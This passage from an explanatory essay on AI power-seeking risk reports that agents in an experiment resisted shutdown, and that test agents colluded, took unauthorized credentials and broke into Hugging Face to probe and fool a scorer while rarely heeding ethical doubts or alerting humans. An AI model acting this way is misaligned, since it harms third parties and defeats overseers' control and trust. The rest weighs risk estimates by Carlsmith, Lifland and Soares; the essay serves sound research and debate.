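Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to read the layout of the grid from the model's internal activity. The recovered maps had only about 70% of the squares right, but they showed roughly where the model and its goal were. When the model made a move that was wrong for the real grid, the move was right for the recovered map about 58% of the time. Those mistakes look like attempts to reach the goal using an inaccurate map. However, altering the model's internal activity at a single layer didn't reliably change its moves, so it isn't certain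 that the model uses the map the probe recovered.

Arghal and colleagues' most useful test for telling goals from habits compared how the model treated a key when it was needed and when it was useless. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. After the door was removed, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. In other grids with two equally short routes, the model took the route with the key 67% of the time.

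Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. That seems a better explanation of its behaviour in these last grids than that it was gathering resources in case they became useful, because it could see the whole grid and there was no door for the key to open. The model therefore seems to have had both an achievement goal and a habit. In real environments, such a habit is usually harder to distinguish from resource gathering, because a spare password or extra computing power might nearly always turn out to be useful.

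### Consistent and erratic failures

If a model has the wrong goal, it should tend to go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do this by splitting their errors into a consistent part, called bias, and an erratic part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For example, two models might each answer a four-option question 100 times and choose the correct answer, A, 40 times. The first model chooses B the other 60 times, while the second divides its mistakes equally among B, C and D. Under squared error, one of the error measures the researchers use, both models have a total error of 1.2. Variance contributes 0.48 to the first model's error and 0.72 to the second's, so their error-incoherence is 40% and 60% respectively.

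Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming problems that require a series of actions, and the models' attitudes to matters such as being disconnected. In every area, failures became more erratic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

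Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question to control for difficulty. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were clearly more erratic. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were, if anything, more erratic, though this trend was noisy. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, or combining several of its answers, made its failures less erratic.

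Hägele and colleagues predict that future failures will sometimes look like industrial accidents, and will be less likely to look like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That would be good news about power-seeking, because an agent that keeps changing course is unlikely to complete a long plan to take control. Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response nearly every time it was asked a question about being disconnected, which doesn't suggest a settled goal of staying switched on.

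The evidence only partly supports the prediction. Hägele and colleagues measured how much the text of open-ended answers varied, but a model could express one attitude in thirty different ways. For multiple-choice questions and programming, they measured departures from a correct answer, which is different from choosing whether to gain power. An agent can also pursue a single goal by very different routes, since finding another way round an obstacle is part of goal-directed behaviour.

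Erratic behaviour isn't very reassuring either when a system has an avoidance goal or a side constraint. A single lapse breaks it, and even a tiny chance of a lapse in each run adds up over many runs, like the guard's yearly risk.

### Shutdown partway through a task

Some experiments test directly for self-preservation, one of the behaviours on Bostrom's list. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which models answered a series of questions. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next question would switch them off. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. They conclude that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be hard to eliminate.

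Thorstad accepts that the findings suggest some resistance to shutdown in current systems, but he thinks most of the results for twelve of the models might well count against such resistance being widespread. He separates three claims: that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will do so unless people intervene, and that some will do so even when staying on would lead to an existential catastrophe. The worry about AI takeover depends on the third claim, and he questions whether evidence for the first is enough to support it.

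A common reply is that the instructions were unclear. A model answering a list of questions could read a notice that the machine is about to switch off as an order to allow the shutdown, or as a warning about an obstacle to its task. If it took the notice as a warning, it might prevent the shutdown in order to do as it was told. If this is the whole explanation, a plain order to accept shutdown should end the resistance. Schlatter and colleagues think resistance may be hard to eliminate, which suggests it could persist despite such an order. But resisting an ambiguous notice is still weak evidence about what a model would do when both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

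The experiment also can't show what kind of goal leads a model to resist. Shutdown comes while questions remain, so a model would have reason to resist whether its goal was to finish them or never to be switched off. A model might also resist because training has taught it to push past anything that interrupts its work. Experimenters could distinguish the two goals by announcing the shutdown after the last question, when only a model with the second goal would still have a reason to resist. To test for the trained habit, they could tell the model that another system will answer the remaining questions just as well. A model whose only goal is to get them answered could then allow the shutdown, but a habit of pushing on might persist.

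### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents' motives in much more detail than any laboratory test, though the conditions were less controlled.

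The agents were taking a test in which they had to exploit particular software flaws. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of these later joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

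Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read a record of their actions and fail them for cheating. They therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

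METR examined 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined the attack. AI systems classified the motives in the agents' written reasoning, and one agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
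| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records. Early press coverage had described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions. METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely, and the two motives often overlapped, since a record of an earlier attempt could also show how the scorer worked. So the ranking of motives is less certain than the finding that nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer.

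These agents appeared to have the achievement goal of getting a passing score. They also tried to avoid disqualification, but only because it would have stopped them from passing. They changed their methods whenever something got in their way, as goal-directed agents do. One of the main organisers hoped that Hugging Face's systems would let it swap its impossible task for an easier one. When other agents found no sign of this, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, though its run ended soon afterwards.

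After this incident, it is hard to claim that there are no public examples of misaligned AI systems seeking power. The agents took access that nobody had given them because they thought it would help, and two-thirds of the sample showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials more generally. But the incident is limited evidence for instrumental convergence, because that thesis concerns agents with many different final goals. These agents had different tasks, but nearly all were copies of one model trying to get a pass from the same kind of scorer. In Thorstad's terms, they pursued power, but METR's findings don't suggest that they wanted lasting control over people.

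The agents' attitude to the rules is more worrying. METR found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did refuse to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and none did so. In Carlsmith's terms, most of these agents had some inhibitions, but not enough to outweigh a modest hope of passing a test. Their behaviour is less reassuring than GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours in an imaginary case, from which Thorstad took some comfort.

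The agents' attitude to their own survival fits Bostrom's list less well. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks or end their runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of these were nearly out of time or believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose. One with a large budget left also agreed after other agents pressed it to. Another prepared a risky experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer, because the likely benefit didn't justify the risk to its own score. Submitting an answer also ended an agent's run, and some agents passed their notes to others as the end approached. This suggests that they valued staying on mainly as a means of passing or helping others to pass, which is hard to reconcile with an avoidance goal of never being switched off.

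The break-in does not necessarily contradict Hägele and colleagues' prediction either, even though hundreds of agents worked on the same few projects for days. They measured separate runs of a model, whereas these agents could influence one another. At the busiest stage, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for several hours joined the attack, many soon after one agent announced a success. One agent's discovery could therefore set the direction for hundreds of others, however erratic each might have been alone, and tests that run one agent at a time would miss this.

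The incident also doesn't settle Krakovna's question about goals and habits. METR found that agents often had no clear explanation of how the attack would help them, and joined hoping to find something interesting to share. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to work with other agents in certain situations, which could explain why they took orders from strangers. Similarly, a system that has passed thousands of tests in training might develop a general habit of investigating whatever assigns its scores. In this case, that habit would look almost the same as the goal of passing. To tell them apart, you could assure an agent that it had already passed and see whether it kept investigating the scorer.

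According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents besides the break-in, across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped restricted environments to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log these incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including how the agents' motives arose from training and deployment. METR's own investigation of the break-in didn't cover training.

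## Estimating the risk: avoiding catastrophe or reaching a safe state

People who want to avoid an existential catastrophe could also describe their goal as reaching a state in which such a catastrophe is very unlikely. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks that people who consider only whether humanity avoids catastrophe will underestimate the risk.

### Multiplying the premises

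Carlsmith gives each of his six premises a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the six numbers. Christian Tarsney, who later wrote the paper on whether agents pursue power by default, used the same method when he reviewed the report:

0.55 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 ≈ 0.035,

or a 3.5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Tarsney | Lifland |
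| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People can build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 40% | 90% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 95% |
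| All six | 5% | 3.5% | 30% |

Lifland's overall estimate is more than eight times Tarsney's, although he never gives a premise more than 2.25 times the probability that Tarsney does. Multiplying the six probabilities compounds their moderate disagreements into a much larger one.

Of the twelve reviewers who published their figures, half put the risk at 2% or less. Thorstad's estimate was the lowest, at 0.00002%, because he gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave the highest estimate, at over 77%.

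Carlsmith didn't claim much precision either. His total ranged from about 0.1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, since AI systems could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, for example if somebody deployed a dangerous system by accident. Lifland similarly put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%, above his 30% for the six premises.

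### Win conditions

Lifland's complaint uses an idea from strategy board games. Good players often aim for a "win condition", a position from which they are fairly confident of winning, such as holding a very strong set of cards. He thinks people should plan for AI the same way. The ultimate win condition would be a world where well-aligned AI systems make the future go well and there is almost no chance that anyone will create misaligned ones that ruin it.

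Humanity could also aim for a less ambitious position that is stable enough to hold for a while. In Lifland's example, the main developers agree to slow down, people use aligned, non-APS systems to stop dangerous systems from appearing, and researchers use the time to work on alignment.

He accepts that estimating the chance of avoiding catastrophe is technically fine. If the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is 5%, the chance of avoiding it is 95%, however you phrase the question. But he thinks the people making the estimates will go wrong in two ways.

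The risk that AI systems will disempower humanity depends partly on how many developers can build them. People who estimate the risk may overlook this, because they tend to imagine one system, or a few, and ask whether it would succeed. If it fails, someone else can build another. Suppose that twenty developers each deploy a system with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each system seems fairly safe, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. To be safe, humanity has to reach a state where no developer will deploy such a system.

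If a safe state is hard to reach, it could be right to give a premise a very high probability, but people estimating the risk may be reluctant to do so because it feels overconfident.

The number of developers matters less if few people can afford to build these systems. An anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, objected to comparing AI with climate change because far more people can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems. If only three companies can build them, an agreement between them might be enough, but only until the technology gets cheaper.

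Carlsmith's numbers illustrate the difference between avoiding catastrophe and being safe. His estimate leaves a 95% chance that the catastrophe he describes won't happen by 2070. You can divide this 95% according to which premise fails first.

| First premise to fail | Chance | Humanity's position in 2070 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35.0% | Nobody can afford to build APS systems yet |
| 2 | 13.0% | People can build them but have no strong incentive to |
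| 3 | 31.2% | Safe ones aren't much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones |
| 4 | 7.3% | Safe ones are much harder to build, but none has done enormous damage |
| 5 | 8.1% | Some have done enormous damage, but humanity hasn't permanently lost power |
| 6 | 0.3% | Humanity has lost power, but this isn't a catastrophe |

In the first row, which accounts for more than a third of the 95%, people haven't solved the problem and may face all of it in 2071. The third row looks most like a lasting solution, but it may not be one. One reader of the report pointed out that companies that pay slightly more to make their systems safe could gradually lose out to companies that don't. Someone could also use a perfectly obedient system to set up a dictatorship.

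Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a nearly ideal future would be too broad for his report, because it would involve the chance that people misuse aligned AI, that the future is merely mediocre, or that something unrelated to AI destroys humanity first. But he agreed that it is important to ask how likely humanity is to reach a state where nobody will deploy systems that disempower it, and said his report could have emphasised this more.

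Lifland replied that a state can be stable enough to prevent obvious catastrophes and still be far from ideal. This seems to answer most of Carlsmith's objection. A reader of *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith's 2025 essay, suggested defining an "endgame" as a situation where AI poses almost no existential risk, either permanently or for long enough to let people plan the future carefully. You could estimate the chance of reaching an endgame without deciding what an ideal future would be. Carlsmith starts the essay from the goal states that people should aim for.

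Lifland saw some advantages in asking about avoidance, and recommended at least making both estimates and reconciling them. His own 30% estimate comes from Carlsmith's premises, so we can't tell from it what he would have concluded by starting from win conditions.

### Many ways to fail

Soares objects to the multiplication itself, arguing in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that it encourages the "multi-stage fallacy". People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability around 50%, so the result depends mostly on the number of steps. Six steps at 50% give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, with Carlsmith's 5% between the two.

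Soares also thinks people underestimate how closely the premises are connected. If the first few come true, they probably share a cause, which may make the later ones very likely too. For example, if governments and companies are generally bad at dealing with danger, they will probably deploy unsafe systems and then fail to respond properly when those systems do damage.

Carlsmith tried to reduce such biases by adding versions of the argument with only three premises, and positively phrased versions about how humanity might be fine. Soares thinks using three premises helps a little but the positive phrasing doesn't help at all. In the positive versions, humanity avoids the catastrophe if any one of several things goes right. Someone who gives each of six things a 50% chance ends up 98% confident of survival.

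He would like to see an argument on which humanity needs several things to go right together. In his example, it survives until 2070 only if:

- it has at least 20 years to prepare;
- the technical problem of alignment is fairly easy;
- AI researchers take alignment seriously and deal with it competently.

Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give only a 22.5% chance of survival. These figures aren't Soares's own, but they show that equally moderate-looking numbers can lead to the opposite conclusion if you start from survival. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains the contrast by how catastrophe happens. Carlsmith's model requires six conditions to all be true, whereas in Soares's, any one of several can be enough.

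Carlsmith replied that some claims really do require many things to be true. If somebody predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that leaving a claim whole can hide how much it requires. He also doubted that humanity needs everything on Soares's list, since it might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance. If humanity had a 40% chance of surviving when at least one of the three items was missing, its overall chance would be 53.5% instead of 22.5%.

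There is some evidence that people's estimates of the risk differ depending on whether they estimate it directly or premise by premise. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the median estimates of superforecasters, people with very good records of prediction, from a project by the forecasting company Good Judgment. Their medians for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. Their median for the overall risk by 2070 was 1%, about five times as high.

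Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. Soares got 77% from three premises and 69% from six, and took this as a sign that he had partly fallen for the fallacy himself.

All three differences are in the direction Soares would predict, but they also have other explanations. The product of a group's medians needn't equal the median of its members' products. Kokotajlo's overall figure may also include catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

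The format can't explain most of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith, because they also gave probabilities for the same three premises. Carlsmith gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%. Carlsmith had tried to keep his three-premise and six-premise versions consistent, so his numbers may still reflect the longer version. But the gap is too large for that alone to explain, and their discussion shows that they disagree on several points of substance.

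Soares is less hopeful than Carlsmith that AI disasters short of extinction would serve as warnings. Soares thinks few systems will be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, so he doesn't expect many warnings of that size. He also doubts that people would learn from one, since COVID-19 did about ten trillion dollars of damage and he expected governments to do little about the next pandemic. Carlsmith points to how strongly people reacted to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thinks research bans and intense international coordination might well follow if a rogue AI system killed 50 million people.

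### Risk by a date and risk in the end

Carlsmith has raised his estimate since he published the report in April 2021. In May 2022, he put the risk by 2070 at over 10%. In November 2025, he was leaving Open Philanthropy, the funder he had written the report for, to join the AI company Anthropic. He wrote then that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This estimate has no end date and doesn't refer to the six premises, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

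An invented example shows how much the end date can matter. Suppose that each year brings a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance that humanity becomes lastingly safe, until one of them happens. The chance of catastrophe within T years is

½ × (1 − 0.98ᵀ).

| Time | Catastrophe | Lasting safety | Neither yet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 40 years | 28% | 28% | 45% |
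| 100 years | 43% | 43% | 13% |
| In the end | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Humanity has a 72% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the next 40 years, but only a 50% chance of ever becoming safe. In most of the cases where it avoids catastrophe for 40 years, it either still isn't safe or became safe only after years of luck.

An estimate of the risk by a given date can also be misleading about which policies would help. Suppose one policy halves the yearly risk of catastrophe and another doubles the yearly chance of reaching lasting safety. Either would reduce the eventual risk from 50% to 33%, but the first would reduce the 40-year risk from 28% to 15%, and the second only to 23%. Stopping everything for 40 years, with no danger and no progress towards safety, would reduce the 40-year risk to zero but leave the eventual risk at 50%.

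In reality, people might use the 40 years well. Soares thinks humanity would have much better odds if AI that matches people's general abilities arrived after 2070. Most of the survival probability in his estimate comes from the possibility that humanity has more time than he expects.

The superforecasters also gave higher numbers for a later date. They put the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 1%, and the chance that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by then at 40%. They put the chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6% if people develop AGI by 2070. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% risk by 2200, not counting the risk from AGI that arrives after 2070. The questions are worded differently, so the later date may not explain the whole increase.

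Still, there are good reasons to estimate the risk by a specific date. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, will probably live to see whether the claims were right. Nobody can check an estimate of the eventual outcome for a very long time, and making one requires forecasting politics and technology over centuries. He also hesitated to defer to the superforecasters partly because their record on long-term questions is less proven. A 10% risk in the next few decades also calls for more urgent action than the same risk spread over a thousand years.

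Lifland sensibly advises estimating both the chance of catastrophe by a given date and the chance of reaching lasting safety by then, because together they put a lower and an upper limit on the eventual risk. In the invented example, catastrophe and lasting safety each have a 28% chance of happening within 40 years, so the eventual risk of catastrophe is between 28% and 72%. Carlsmith's 5% estimate for 2070 is similarly a lower limit, but his report doesn't estimate the chance that humanity is lastingly safe by then, so it gives no upper limit.

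### Not building it, or making sure that nobody does

"Avoiding power-seeking AI" is ambiguous in a similar way. In an online discussion of an essay on power-seeking AI, one commenter pointed out that there might be plausible ways for people to avoid building it, but that humanity also needs somebody to make sure that nobody else builds it, or that it can't take over if they do.

The essay's author thought that a trained professional could use AI safely, though reckless or malicious people might not. Another participant said he would still strongly expect human extinction even if technical progress made AI that safe. The commenter considered a more optimistic view, that AI systems that don't seek power might be so useful that hardly anybody would want to build power-seeking ones, and governments could easily police the few who did. This might work if the safe systems were as good as the power-seeking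 ones, but it would be much harder if seeking power gave a system an advantage that its owners wanted.

For a company, not building power-seeking AI is like a side constraint, which it can satisfy by building nothing. Making sure that nobody builds it is an avoidance goal with no end date, since the company would have to watch itself and every other developer for as long as anyone could build such a system.

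People might want to give that job to an AI system. Soares thinks humanity needs a "pivotal action" that ends the period of greatest danger. His example is using an AI system to stop any other from wiping out humanity, then handing control to some process that can make the future go well. This is delicate work, and he points out that a system with no concern for people would have many cruder and more destructive options.

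A system with this job would be much like the guard with the hundred-year job, except that its job might never end. It would have a reason to resist shutdown and, because the threat would come from people, to control who can buy chips and what researchers can study. Asking a system to protect people from power-seeking AI could therefore give it a strong reason to seek power over them.

A system told only not to seek power itself would have no such reason, but it wouldn't stop anyone else from seeking it. Developers could give it both instructions, but it might then be unable to do the job without breaking the constraint.

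People could instead keep the ambitious goal for themselves and give AI systems smaller tasks, such as checking one data centre's records by Friday. Lifland's intermediate win condition is closer to this, because it relies on agreements between developers and on policing by AI systems that lack at least one of the APS properties. Carlsmith also supports using coordination and enforcement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do so safely. But the enforcer would need authority over developers everywhere, and Carlsmith lists extreme concentrations of power among the risks that this approach could make worse.
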